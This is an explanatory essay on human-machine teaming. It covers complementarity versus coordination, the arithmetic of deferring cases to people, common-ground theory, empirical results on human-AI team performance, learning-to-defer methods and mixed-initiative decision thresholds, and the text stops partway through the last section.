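# Complementarity and coordination in human-machine teams: when the system should act and when the human should

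## What it means to complement a person and to coordinate with one

A human-machine team is a person and a computer system that work on the same task and share its result. Examples include a radiologist who reads scans alongside an image classifier, a driver whose car steers itself on the motorway, and a programmer who leaves part of a job to a software agent. The designer of such a team has to find out whether the person and the system have different strengths, and then arrange the work so that each acts when its strengths matter. Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the other.

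*Complementarity* means that the human and the system make different errors, so together they could do better than either alone. A team that actually outperforms both achieves *complementary team performance*. This requires *coordination*, which means deciding during the work who acts, when, and how the other party learns of it.

### Licklider's division of labour

The proposal that people and computers should divide intellectual work according to their strengths goes back at least to Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). Licklider, an American psychologist, recorded how he spent his working hours in the spring and summer of 1957 and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. Once he had to compare six experimental measurements of how well listeners understand speech through noise, but no two experimenters had defined the ratio of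 speech to noise in the same way. He calculated for several hours to make the data comparable, then saw what he needed in a few seconds. He admitted that this was a sample of one, but it suggested that computers could do the preparation and leave people more time to think.

In Licklider's scheme, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. Between those steps, computers would do the routine work of calculating, plotting, simulating and testing models against data. The partnership was valuable because the partners differed. Computers were fast and accurate but could perform only one or a few elementary operations at a time, while people were slow and noisy but could change their own program when new information arrived. Licklider also left very rare situations to people because, although each is improbable, the chance that at least one will occur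 is too large to neglect. If 200 independent mishaps each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening on a given day, the chance that at least one happens that day is about 18%.

A list of what people and machines each do well can go out of date as machines improve, and parts of this one have. Licklider gave the computer "a clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and pattern-matching, where image classifiers now compete with specialists. He partly expected this, conceding that machines would one day outdo the brain in most of its functions and guessing that the partnership might last 10 years or 500.

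Whether a machine complements a person also depends on the situation. In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) recount how human-factors researchers from the 1950s onwards tried to write general rules for which functions belong to people and which to machines. The rules kept failing because people and machines share many functions, which of them does better changes with circumstances, and automation alters the task that remains. They compare this to a five-year-old helping with the dishes, which leaves the adult with less washing but more supervising.

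Licklider had already described how a person and a computer can complement each other but coordinate too slowly for it to be useful. In his example, a commander directing a battle knows what to ask, and a computer of Licklider's day can calculate the answer. The commander formulates the problem one day and spends the next with a programmer. The following week, the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate the answer, but by then the battle is over.

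### Horvitz's separate directions

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, has treated complementarity and coordination as separate ideas in his public talks. Chen, who attended a 2019 talk by Horvitz, reports in *Keynote* that Horvitz began with Licklider's hopes and then named four opportunities: models that join human and machine knowledge, the complementarity of human and machine perception, the coordination of initiatives, and support for human attention, memory and judgement. In *People and Machines*, an abstract for a lecture in South Korea, Horvitz (2023) again lists complementarity separately from guiding "a mix of machine and human initiatives". His earlier lecture slides, *Connections* (Horvitz, 2015), also separate the mix of initiatives from coordination, which he described as a continuous process of contributing, signalling and monitoring. For a designer, those last two belong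 together, because deciding who should act achieves little unless the other party knows what was decided.

Horvitz's examples help show that complementarity and coordination are distinct, which a research agenda alone does not prove. In a 2020 lecture reported by GeekWire, he illustrated complementarity with a contest in detecting breast cancer on digitised lymph-node sections. The best pathologist had an error rate of 3.4%, better than the best neural networks of the time. With the networks' input added, the rate fell to 0.5%, lower than either achieved alone. For coordination, in Chen's account, he used a robotic surgical system studied at Johns Hopkins University. Unlike a pathologist and a network reading a still tissue section, a surgeon and a robot can do harm if both move at the wrong moment, however well their skills fit together.

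Research on complementarity has the same gap. *Learning to Complement Humans*, a paper quoted in VentureBeat's *Microsoft chief scientist humans and AI work better together than alone*, treated interaction mainly as querying people for answers and left more complex, interleaved interaction for later work.

### The same strengths, two different results

An invented example shows the difference in numbers. A clinic has 1,000 photographs of skin marks to sort into harmless and suspicious. The doctor and the system would both be right on 760 of them. Only the doctor would be right on 90, only the system on 120, and neither on 30. Working alone, the doctor would get 760 + 90 = 850 right, or 85%, and the system 760 + 120 = 880, or 88%. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would get 970 right, or 97%, missing only the 30 that both get wrong.

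Now let the system decide most cases and pass some to the doctor. This is *deferral*: the system passes a whole case to the human instead of deciding it. Let *h* be the number of deferred cases that only the doctor gets right, and *s* the number of deferred cases that only the system would have got right. Each of the *h* cases adds a correct answer to the system's own 880, and each of the *s* cases takes one away:

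team's correct answers = 880 + *h* − *s*

Deferring a photograph that both would get right, or both wrong, costs the doctor time and leaves the score unchanged.

| What the system defers | *h* | *s* | Team score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (system alone) | 0 | 0 | 88% |
| Everything (doctor alone) | 90 | 120 | 85% |
| 200 cases at random, on average | 18 | 24 | 87.4% |
| 200 well-chosen cases | 70 | 30 | 92% |
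| Exactly the 90 that only the doctor gets right | 90 | 0 | 97% |

Complementarity is the same in every row because neither the doctor's nor the system's skill at reading photographs changes. But the team that defers 200 cases at random does slightly worse than the system alone, while the team that defers 200 well-chosen cases gains four percentage points. Random deferral cannot help on average here, however many cases are deferred, because the system is right more often than the doctor when the two disagree.

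A system can pick out 70 of those 90 photographs without having the answers only if its errors follow a pattern, and errors often do. For example, most of the 90 might be photographs taken under yellow light, which the system habitually misreads. A *blind spot* like this is a kind of situation in which one party errs systematically, usually without detecting it. The doctor may have one too, perhaps a rare type of mark that she always takes for a harmless one, and those cases would be among the 120. A designer who knows where the blind spots lie can use that knowledge to choose cases instead of guessing.

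Such knowledge can go out of date. According to Chen, Horvitz warned in the 2019 talk that updates to a decision-support system in healthcare can create incompatibility. In the clinic, a new version that scored 90% on its own might still hurt the team if its remaining errors were now on photographs that the doctor had learned not to check.

The arithmetic assumes that the doctor does as well on deferred cases as she would alone, and that the photographs can wait for her. Otherwise, the timing of deferrals also matters. If the 200 well-chosen cases all arrived at the end of a long shift, and the doctor missed 40 of the 70 that only she could get right as a result, the team's accuracy would fall from 92% back to 88%, erasing the gain from choosing the cases well.

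Coordination cannot make up for missing complementarity either. Suppose the system gets 880 photographs right, including all 850 that the doctor gets right. No way of dividing the cases between them could then raise the team's accuracy above 88%. Good coordination might still save the doctor time, which is sometimes reason enough to want it.

### Taking turns on a continuous task

Photographs come one at a time, but driving, surgery and programming are continuous, and the human and the system take turns. A *turn* is a stretch of the task during which one party acts and the other watches or waits. A *handoff* is a change of turn in the middle of the task, as when a self-steering car approaches roadworks it cannot manage and passes control to the driver. The later return of control to the system is the *handback*. In an *intervention*, one party steps in while the other is acting, as when the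 driver seizes the wheel from the system or the system brakes while the driver is driving.

*Initiative* means taking the next step unprompted. In the older machines that Licklider contrasted with his symbiosis, the operator supplied all the initiative. In a *mixed-initiative* system, either party may take the next step. The computer scientist Marti Hearst, introducing the essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, described this as a flexible strategy in which each party contributes what it does best at the most appropriate time. Her definition covers both complementarity (what each party does best) and coordination (when it contributes).

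Taking the initiative well is hard for a machine. It has to recognise that there is something useful to do, work out which part of the problem suits it, and fit its result into what the person is already doing, while uncertain about what the person wants. Sometimes it is better to ask or wait. The *threshold probability* is the probability at which two options, such as acting and asking, have equal expected value. Horvitz's 1998 scheduling assistant, LookOut, used estimated probabilities of this sort to choose between acting, asking and doing nothing.

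### Joint activity and common ground

People hand over, interrupt and take turns all day with little apparent effort. A leading account of how they do this comes from the study of conversation. Clark (1996) observes in *Common ground* that two people who act jointly have to coordinate both what they do and when they do it. To do so they draw on *common ground*, roughly the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they share and take each other to share.

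Klein and colleagues extended this account from conversation to relay races, road traffic and automation. They call something a *joint activity* if the parties intend to work together and what each one does depends on what the other does. Two musicians who play the same piece in separate rooms are not playing a duet, and two authors who each write half a paper and then combine the halves have worked in parallel. By this standard the skin clinic hardly counts as a joint activity, since the doctor and the system never work on the same photograph together. A handoff on the motorway plainly does, and it requires much more of both parties.

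Clark's definition of common ground is exact enough to use as a design test. It rests on a *shared basis*, some event or situation *b*. A proposition *p* is common ground for a group if three things hold:

1. Every member has information that *b* holds.
2. *b* indicates to every member that every member has that information.
3. *b* indicates to the members that *p*.

Clark's example is a father and son looking at a conch shell on a beach. The scene in front of them is *b*, and the fact that a shell lies between them is *p*. A rival definition requires an endless series: I know *p*, I know that you know *p*, I know that you know that I know *p*, and so on. Clark rejects it as a description of anyone's mind because no one could hold infinitely many such beliefs.

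If the car's software records in an internal log that it is about to give up control, the record fails the test even if it is accurate, because the driver has no access to it and so there is no shared basis. A chime gives the driver some information but does not establish the second condition, because the system has no evidence that the driver heard it. A chime comes closer if the driver then grips the wheel and the car senses the grip and confirms it on the display. Joint activity, according to *Using Language*, is impossible without communication, but Clark counts language "in its broadest sense", so a hand on the wheel can qualify.

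Common ground often fails without either party noticing. One party assumes that the other knows something, the other does not know there is anything to ask about, and the first takes the absence of a question as confirmation. Klein and colleagues find this pattern in a simulator study of airline pilots by Nadine Sarter and David Woods. After the pilots had programmed altitude limits for their approach, the controller moved them to another runway. When they entered the new runway, the software deleted the limits, which still applied. The only sign was that two indications disappeared from the display. Of 18 experienced pilots, 4 never noticed or understood what had happened, and 12 of the other 14 could not recover before the aircraft broke the limits. The failure lay in what each side's actions conveyed to the other, since the pilots knew the limits and the automation could fly them.

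More communication doesn't always help, because coordination takes time and effort. Klein and colleagues list time lost waiting for the other party, effort spent managing the handoff, work wasted before everyone learns of a change of direction, and the added difficulty of tracing a fault through several moving parts. A relay team that ran 400 metres with 24 runners instead of four would have fresher runners but would lose the race because of the time spent passing the baton. A system that consults a person at every step has the same problem.

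These ideas may not fully carry over to machines. Klein and colleagues report William Clancey's objection that a program has tasks but no projects of its own, and so should be called an assistant rather than a collaborator. They still used the language of teamwork to guide design, but granted that no automation that existed or was foreseeable at the time could enter fully into the commitments people make to one another. At best, they thought, it might one day join a team as a young child does. That judgement dates from 2004, long before software could hold an open-ended conversation, and needs to be tested again. Their practical requirements have held up better. Each party should be able to predict and redirect the other, and notice when they have lost common ground.

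Clark's theory has had trouble outside conversation too. *Reconsidering Common Ground* applied it to a recorded fragment of an abdominal operation and found it difficult to use for analysis. *Reconsidering Clark's Theory in CSCW*, from the field of computer-supported cooperative work, traces most such criticisms to the parts of the theory about spoken conversation and defends the broader model of joint action with another case study. Two cases are too few to settle the dispute, but designers of human-machine teams mostly need the broader model, since so much of the signalling in those teams is nonverbal.

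### Other uses of the words

In multi-agent learning, where several programs learn to act in a shared environment, "coordination" often means something different, namely choosing compatible actions at the same moment. Two robots meeting in a corridor can pass if both keep to their own left or both keep to their own right, but they block each other if one goes left and the other right. Neither robot needs any special strength, and there is no turn to hand over. The difficulty is settling on the same one of two equally good solutions.

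Clark also draws on this tradition, through Thomas Schelling's work on coordination problems and David Lewis's on the devices that solve them, such as an explicit agreement to meet at a particular hall at eight. The two senses overlap wherever parties must agree on a time or a convention. They differ in a handoff, where one party should stop as the other starts. A program that has learned to match its partner's simultaneous moves may still interrupt at the wrong time.

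Definitions of coordination vary even within research on human teams. Klein and colleagues found one definition of it as managing dependencies between activities, and another that ties it to a script everyone understands. A third, by Mary Zalesny and colleagues, describes it as a complementary ordering of behaviour in time. "Complementary" here means that the actions fit together in sequence, whether or not team members make different mistakes.

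## Finding out who is better at what, and assigning cases

To assign cases well, a designer has to know how often the person and the system err, and whether they err on the same cases. Two accuracy figures do not reveal this, so the designer has to compare the two parties case by case:

1. Collect a sample of cases for which someone can establish the correct answer.
2. Let the person and the system answer every case separately, and record both answers before either party sees the other's.
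3. Count the cases that both got right, that only the person got right, that only the system got right, and that neither did. Look for features that set the person's successes apart from the system's.
4. Choose a rule for assigning cases or combining answers, run the team under it on new cases, and compare the result with what each party achieves alone.

The last step needs new cases because a rule that fits one sample also fits that sample's accidents.

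Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, state the final comparison formally. A *loss* is a number that grows with error, such as the share of wrong answers or the average distance from the true value. If *L* stands for average loss, a team achieves complementary team performance when

*L*(team) < min(*L*(human), *L*(system))

that is, when its loss is below the smaller of the two separate losses. Beating the person alone is not enough.

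### Potential and realised gains

The condition is either met or not, so it doesn't measure how much a team could gain or how much it does gain. To show both, Hemmer and colleagues use an example of 25 decisions. The system alone gets 13 wrong and the person alone gets 15 wrong, including 5 that both get wrong. The system makes fewer errors, so the team could improve on it by at most 13 correct answers. The person alone got 8 of these right, which Hemmer and colleagues call the *inherent* potential. The other 5 are the *collaborative* potential, because the team can solve them only by reaching an answer that neither had alone. For example, a classifier may find no cancer and a radiologist may suspect a malignant tumour, when the tumour is in fact benign. The radiologist might realise this on learning which part of the scan the classifier relied on.

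Now suppose the team makes 9 errors. It has gained 4 correct answers out of a possible 13, or 31%. The person corrected 3 of the system's errors, and the two together solved 3 cases that each would have got wrong alone, but they also got 2 wrong that the system alone would have got right. A designer who saw only the net gain of 4 would not know that stopping people from overruling correct answers could add another 2.

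The same split works for errors that vary in size, such as a wrong price. On each case, the inherent potential is the error of the party that is stronger overall minus the error of the weaker party, or zero if the weaker party's error is not smaller. The collaborative potential is the smaller of the two errors. If the system is stronger overall but misjudges a house's price by $100,000, and the person misjudges it by $60,000, the inherent potential is $40,000 and the collaborative potential is $60,000.

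Deferral can achieve only the inherent part, because the team's answer always comes from either the human or the system. In the skin clinic, deferral could therefore correct at most 90 of the system's 120 errors.

### Why the two parties make different errors

Hemmer and colleagues trace complementarity to two sources. The first is *information asymmetry*, where one party has information the other lacks, as when a doctor has talked to the patient and the classifier has only the scan. The second is *capability asymmetry*, where both have the same information but process it differently. They ran an experiment on each.

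In the first experiment, 101 people estimated the prices of 15 houses. Each person gave an estimate, then saw the system's prediction and adjusted it to give a final answer. The system had data on each house's street, city, size and numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. Some participants had only the same data, while others also saw a photograph of the house, which the system did not have.

| Average error, except in the last row | Without photograph | With photograph |
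|---|---|---|
| Person alone | $251,282 | $200,510 |
| System alone | $163,080 | $163,080 |
| Team | $160,095 | $148,009 |
| Inherent potential | $42,995 | $61,970 |
| Share of inherent potential realised | 34% | 45% |

Only the teams with photographs beat the system by a statistically significant margin. The photograph increased what people could contribute, and they also used a larger share of that potential contribution, although knowing more than the system might have led them to ignore its advice. In both groups, however, the collaborative part was about −$12,000. When the system's estimate was better, people tended to move it towards their own.

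The second experiment kept the information equal and varied the system. In it, 144 people classified 15 distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as dog or aeroplane, with advice from one of two image classifiers. Hemmer and colleagues had trained one classifier in the ordinary way and a complementary one with human answers as extra labels, to push it towards the images that people find hard. Both classifiers got about 27% of the images wrong, and people working alone got about 30% wrong. Teams got 24.7% wrong with the ordinary classifier and 14.6% wrong with the complementary one.

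People using the complementary classifier corrected about 3.3 of its errors on average, but introduced about 1.5 new ones by overruling it when it was right. People may be more likely to overrule correct answers from a system that errs on images they find easy.

The choice of images also favored the complementary classifier. Over the whole test set it made more errors than the ordinary one, 33.75% against 26.66%, but Hemmer and colleagues picked 15 images on which the two were equally accurate and made different errors. The experiment therefore shows that people can benefit from a classifier that makes different errors, but not whether that benefit would outweigh the additional errors on an ordinary stream of images. Both experiments also asked participants for their own answer first, which may have made them think harder than if they had seen the advice from the start.

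### Results across 106 experiments

Most teams in the research literature have done less well. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments that measured people alone, systems alone and the two together. It analysed 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and July 2023, according to MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

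On average, the teams scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better party (*g* = −0.23). If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a random team score would beat a random score from the better party about 44% of the time. The loss is modest, but people usually form such teams expecting a gain.

Teams did significantly better at creating content than at making decisions, such as classifying an image or forecasting demand. The average effect was positive for creating content and negative for decisions. But only about a tenth of the papers examined creation, so there is much less evidence for that finding.

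The other difference depends on whether the person or the system is better alone. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the system 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying images of birds, people scored 81%, the system 73% and the two together 90%. Thomas Malone, one of the three researchers, suggests that someone who is better at a task is probably also better at knowing when to trust the system. Another possible explanation is that when the system is usually right, a person who overrules it without good reason will more often replace a correct answer than fix a wrong one. Neither explanation is proven, because the comparison is between different experiments, and tasks on which people beat the system may differ from the rest in other ways.

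The systems in these studies are also old. Few of the experiments can have used the conversational systems that became widely available at the end of 2022, and none used the much stronger ones of 2025 and 2026. Better systems do not necessarily make better teams. If newer systems alone now outperform people on tasks where people used to do better, the pattern in the older studies predicts more losses for teams on decision tasks. The results on creation tasks are more encouraging, since a person can now go through many rounds of drafting and correction with a system. Measuring either effect today requires new experiments that test the person alone, the system alone and the team.

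### Strong enough to help, not yet strong enough to replace

The theoretical model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives one reason why a stronger system can make a team less worthwhile. It subtracts what a person loses by using advice badly from what they could gain by using it perfectly. If the loss is larger, the person does worse with the advice than without it.

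The possible gain depends on how much of the system's information is new to the person. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a disease, and the doctor and the system each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. After a positive result from either one alone, the chance that the patient is ill is 6.5%. If their judgements rest on separate evidence, two positive results raise it to 83.1%, perhaps enough to justify treatment. If both read the same X-ray, the second positive adds far less, and a doctor who treats it as independent confirmation counts the same evidence twice, a mistake Amin and colleagues call *correlation neglect*.

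In their model, the person and the system each draw on a pool of clues about an unknown quantity. The *overlap*, λ, is the share of the system's clues that the person already has. *Precision* measures how closely someone's information pins down the truth: the higher it is, the smaller the expected error. Let *p*₀ be the precision of what anyone would know beforehand, *p*ₕ that of the person's information and *p*ₛ that of the system's, and let *T* be the sum of all three. The expected squared errors are then:

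- person alone: 1 / (*p*₀ + *p*ₕ)
- system alone: 1 / (*p*₀ + *p*ₛ)
- person with advice, neglecting the overlap: 1 / *T* + 2λ*p*ₛ / *T*²

The first term in the last line is the error the person would have if the two sources were independent, and the second is the penalty for overlap. Comparing the three lines gives two thresholds for the system's precision. Advice starts to help the person when *p*ₛ exceeds (*p*₀ + *p*ₕ)(2λ − 1). If λ is below one half, this threshold is negative, so even a weak system helps, because most of what it contributes is new. At the upper threshold, the system alone becomes as accurate as the person with advice. The team beats both the person and the system only when *p*ₛ is between the two thresholds.

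Setting *p*₀ and *p*ₕ to 1 shows how overlap narrows the range:

| Overlap λ | The team beats both parties when *p*ₛ is |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | below 2.56 |
| 0.50 | below 1.41 |
| 0.60 | between 0.40 and 1.21 |
| 0.70 | between 0.80 and 1.06 |
| 0.75 or more | never |

With an overlap of 0.25, the system can have two and a half times the person's precision and still be worth combining with the person. With an overlap of 0.70, combining them is worthwhile only if the system is almost exactly as good as the person. At 0.75, combining them is no longer worthwhile, and the best choice is to use whichever of the two is better alone.

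The model also shows why it helps when the person knows things the system doesn't. The photographs in the house-price experiment correspond to a higher *p*ₕ with the same overlap. With λ at 0.50, increasing *p*ₕ from 1 to 2 raises the upper threshold from 1.41 to 3.

Amin and colleagues conclude that replacing people eventually becomes the better choice as systems improve, but this follows only if people never learn to use the systems better. Someone who correctly allowed for the overlap could never do worse with the advice than without it, so the upper threshold would vanish. Training, or a display that separates new evidence from evidence the person already has, could therefore widen the range. Amin and colleagues also argue that λ stays roughly constant as a system improves, provided the system keeps using the same information. A new sensor or a change in the doctor's routine would change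 λ. They have not measured λ in any real occupation, and they model only one bias, so a hospital cannot use the thresholds in the table to decide when to remove its doctors. The model does offer a possible mechanism for the losses in the experiments, and a reason to measure shared evidence as well as accuracy.

### What the comparison of losses leaves out

A team can satisfy the formal condition for complementarity and still be a bad arrangement. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) criticise researchers for treating the condition as a gold standard. They find it weakly grounded in theory. Hemmer's two asymmetries explain why a person's and a system's answers differ, but not how the two reconcile them.

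Another difficulty is that nobody can check the condition when a decision is due, because checking it requires the correct answers. A past success may not hold after a software update or a change in the patients. The condition is also purely relative, so a careless person and a poor classifier can meet it by performing slightly less badly together than either does alone. The team can improve on average while doing worse for one group of patients. The condition also doesn't distinguish a tiny gain from a large one or account for the resources either requires.

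Ferrario and colleagues use a forensic laboratory to show that closer collaboration can take more effort than it is worth. The laboratory compares voices in noisy recordings of robbery calls with those in interviews of suspects. The examiner and the software are both reliable and usually agree. Combining them more closely would improve accuracy only slightly, and each extra round would take up scarce expert time and require documentation that could withstand cross-examination. The laboratory therefore does better to keep its dependable procedure.

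To account for this, they subtract the cost of working together from the reduction in loss:

net gain = reduction in loss − *r* × cost

where *r* is the smallest improvement that an institution demands for each unit of cost. Suppose a hospital wants at least one error prevented for every hour of a doctor's time. A team that prevents 4 errors in 200 minutes meets this standard, while one that takes 300 minutes does not. Another hospital may reasonably set a different *r*, so a claim that a team is efficient means little unless the hospital publishes the figure it used.

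Ferrario and colleagues would still keep complementary team performance as evidence that a procedure is reliable. A patient who cannot check a diagnosis can reasonably accept it if the procedure behind it has a good record. Past cases in which the team outperformed both the human and the system alone add to that record, as do sound validation, trained staff, monitoring and control of updates. Outperforming both is not a requirement, because no team can beat a system that never errs, and following such a system would be perfectly reliable. Ferrario and colleagues also advise regulators against making complementarity a compliance target, since a mandate would encourage people to optimise a relative, yes-or-no measure and leave the reliability of the whole procedure poorly defined.

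This is a sensible place for the concept, but a record of past successes does not determine who should take the next case. An assignment rule does, using estimates from earlier cases that can go out of date just as the record can.

### When a case is worth the person's time

The simplest assignment rule compares the expected cost of an error with the cost of asking. Suppose an error costs 50 and the person's time on one case costs 6, in whatever units the institution uses. Then

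gain from deferring = 50 × (system's error rate − person's error rate) − 6

where both error rates are for cases of the kind at hand.

| Kind of case | System's error rate | Person's error rate | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 50 × 0.20 − 6 = 4 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.10 | 50 × 0.05 − 6 = −3.5 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.35 | 50 × (−0.05) − 6 = −8.5 |

In case B the person is more accurate than the system, but not by enough to justify the time. Deferring is worthwhile only if the person's error rate is at least 0.12 (6 divided by 50) lower than the system's. The system has a 30% chance of being wrong in both A and C, but deferring A gains 4, while deferring C loses 8.5 because the person is even more likely to be wrong. A system that defers whenever its own chance of error is high will therefore hand both to the person, and lose more on C than it gains on A.

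Applying the rule requires an estimate of the person's error rate for each kind of case, which takes a lot of data. If the system's error rate is 0.30, deferral is worthwhile if the person's rate is below 0.18. Four errors in 40 cases suggest a rate of 0.10, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.23. Forty errors in 400 cases narrow the range to roughly 0.07 to 0.13, which is entirely below 0.18. Few doctors will read 400 test images of every kind, so a designer may have to group similar cases or pool the results of several doctors, which may hide differences between the cases or the doctors.

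When the person can take only a few cases, a positive gain is no longer enough. Each place should go to the case that gains most from it. Add three more cases:

- D, with error rates of 0.40 for the system and 0.05 for the person, gains 11.5.
- E, with 0.45 and 0.40, loses 3.5.
- F, with 0.25 and 0.10, gains 1.5.

With unlimited time, the person should take A, D and F, for a total gain of 17. If the person can take only two cases, they should be D and A, for a gain of 15.5, and F goes to the system even though the person would handle it better. Sending the person the system's least certain cases first would give them E and D instead, for a gain of only 8.

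If some cases take longer than others, gain per minute is a better guide. If cases arrive one by one, it may be worth leaving a place empty. Suppose one place remains and case A has just arrived. Giving A the place gains 4, while saving it for a later case like D would gain 11.5 if one came. Saving the place is better if the chance of such a case is above about 35%, assuming the place would go unused if none came.

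### Learning which cases to defer

A designer can draw up a table of error rates when there are only a few kinds of case. Scans, photographs and free text don't fall into neat categories, so a program has to learn from examples which cases the person is likely to handle better. Researchers developed the main methods for this, known as *learning to defer*, between 2018 and 2023, before today's strongest systems existed.

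An older approach, *rejection learning*, had the system pass on any case in which its confidence fell below a fixed level. It treats cases A and C alike. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, included the person's errors in the training objective. For each case the program sets *d* to 1 if it defers and to 0 if it decides, and training seeks the lowest average of

(1 − *d*) × system's loss + *d* × person's loss

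with an optional charge for each deferral. They showed that rejection learning is the special case in which the person's loss is the same everywhere. In tests on criminal-justice and health records, learning to defer could make the whole arrangement more accurate and less biased, even when the decision-maker was inconsistent or biased. The decision-makers were simulations, however, so the results do not reveal how real judges or doctors would respond to the cases they received.

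This objective is awkward to train on because *d* jumps between 0 and 1, and the usual training methods need a quantity that changes smoothly. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, solved this by treating deferral as one more possible answer. A classifier with ten categories gets an eleventh output, "defer", and training rewards that output on examples that the expert got right. They proved that, with enough data and a sufficiently flexible model, their smooth objective leads to the best possible rule, which is to defer when the expert is more likely to be right than the system's own best answer. In experiments on images and text, again mostly with simulated experts, the method generally outperformed earlier ones.

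Both methods treat the person's behaviour as fixed. As Amin and colleagues point out, the system passes the decision to the person without sharing its information. This keeps the person from counting the same evidence twice, but it rules out any answer that the two could have reached only by exchanging information.

Training for the team's result can also change what the system is good at, which might be worthwhile. Suppose, for example, that out of 1,000 cases, 600 are of a kind that people get right 95% of the time, and 400 are of a kind they get right 60% of the time. A small model can learn only one kind well, reaching 90% on that kind and 50% on the other.

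| What the model learns | Model alone | Best division of the cases by kind |
|---|---|---|
| The 600 that people find easy | 74% | 81% (the person takes everything) |
| The 400 that people find hard | 66% | 93% (the person takes the 600) |

Training for accuracy alone would produce the first model, which would not help this person. The second model is less accurate on its own but makes the team 12 percentage points more accurate than the person working alone.

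*Learning to Complement Humans*, by Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), turned this idea into a training method. It trained the classifier together with the rule for when to consult a person, using an objective that combined the team's errors with a penalty for consulting. On two tasks, classifying galaxies and detecting breast cancer in tissue sections, this gave better team results than the usual approach of training the most accurate classifier first and adding a rule afterwards. Joint training helped most when the model had limited capacity, as in the example above, or when some errors were much more serious than others. The advantage may be smaller with the systems of 2026, since a larger model that can learn both kinds of case well gains less from specializing in one, though even a large model cannot recover information it never receives.

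Hospitals often buy classifiers they cannot retrain. *Enhancing the Reliability and Accuracy of AI-Enabled Diagnosis via Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for this situation called CoDoC, short for Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow. CoDoC leaves the classifier unchanged and learns from past cases at which confidence scores clinicians were right more often than the classifier. For each past case, it needs only the classifier's score, the clinicians' opinion and the eventual diagnosis, not the scan. Depending on a new case's score, it either accepts the classifier's answer or sends the case to clinicians.

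Dvijotham and colleagues compared CoDoC with British breast screening practice, where two readers examine each mammogram and a further opinion settles disagreements. CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. In tuberculosis screening, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial classifiers. These figures come from past records, and a clinician who sees only the cases the system passes on, and knows why it passed them on, may read them differently. The workload falls because clinicians don't read most cases, which also makes it harder to notice if the classifier later deteriorates.

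### Letting the system narrow the choice

Deferral assigns each case to either the person or the system, while advice leaves the final choice to the person, who must judge when to trust the system. The experiments suggest that people often judge this badly. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to avoid this judgement, in which the system removes the options it rates as poor and the person must choose from the rest.

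At each step, a software agent scores every possible action between 0 and 1. The system keeps the highest-scoring action and any other whose score, after a small random boost, is within a margin ε of the highest. If ε is 0 and the boost is negligible, only the top action remains and the person has no choice. If ε is 1, every action remains and the person plays unaided. Values in between leave the person more choice when several actions score about the same, and less, possibly none, when one scores far above the rest.

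The designer finds the best margin by experiment. The random boost helps because it makes the team's average result change smoothly as ε changes. Neighbouring margins then give similar results, so the designer can drop ranges that look poor and concentrate trials on the promising ones. Straitouri and colleagues found that such a search needed fewer trials than one that spread them evenly.

They tested the arrangement on 1,600 people, who each played 10 rounds of a game about containing a wildfire. On a map of 100 squares, the player chose one burning square at a time to extinguish while the fire spread at random to neighbouring squares. The agent, a neural network trained on the game, played much better than people alone. With the best margin, near 0.1, people scored about 30% better than unaided players and 2.3% better than the agent. The 2.3% difference is statistically significant. The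 people and the agent saw the same map, so the gain appears to have come from different capabilities rather than different information.

In principle, the best margin cannot do worse on average than either party alone, because the two extremes are the agent alone and the person alone. But a designer still has to find that margin, and a hospital cannot run the thousands of trials that a game allows. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one toy task, used the same ε in every situation and required a fixed list of possible actions. Their players also could not choose an option that the system had removed. In a forest fire, an officer might know of a blocked road that was missing from the agent's data, and find that the system had removed the only sensible action. An override would solve that problem, but the officer would then have to judge when to trust the agent after all.

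## Deciding whether the system should act, ask or wait

Every photograph in the skin clinic needs an answer, so the designer only has to decide who should give it. But someone reading email or writing code may not want help, so a system that could help has to estimate whether they do. It can then act, ask first, or wait. If it acts at the wrong time, the person has to undo what it did. If it asks too often, it becomes a nuisance, and if it waits, the person may never get help.

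In the late 1990s, researchers disagreed about whether to build software agents that took such steps automatically or better controls for people to take those steps themselves. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz argued for combining the two and set out a way to calculate when the software should take the initiative.

### Two thresholds

The calculation starts from *p*, the probability that the person has a particular goal, such as arranging a meeting, given what the system can observe. The designer then gives each outcome a *utility*, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the person. Each option has two possible outcomes, because the person either wants help or does not. Its expected utility is

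*p* × (utility if the person wants help) + (1 − *p*) × (utility if not)

and the system should choose the option for which this is highest. Suppose the designer settles on these values:

| Option | Person wants help | Person does not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.9*p* |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Wait | 0.2 | 1 | 1 − 0.8*p* |

Acting unasked is ideal when the person wants help and nearly worthless when they don't. Waiting is ideal when they don't want help. If they do, waiting is a slightly smaller mistake than acting unwanted, because they can still do the job themselves. Asking takes a little of the person's time in either case.

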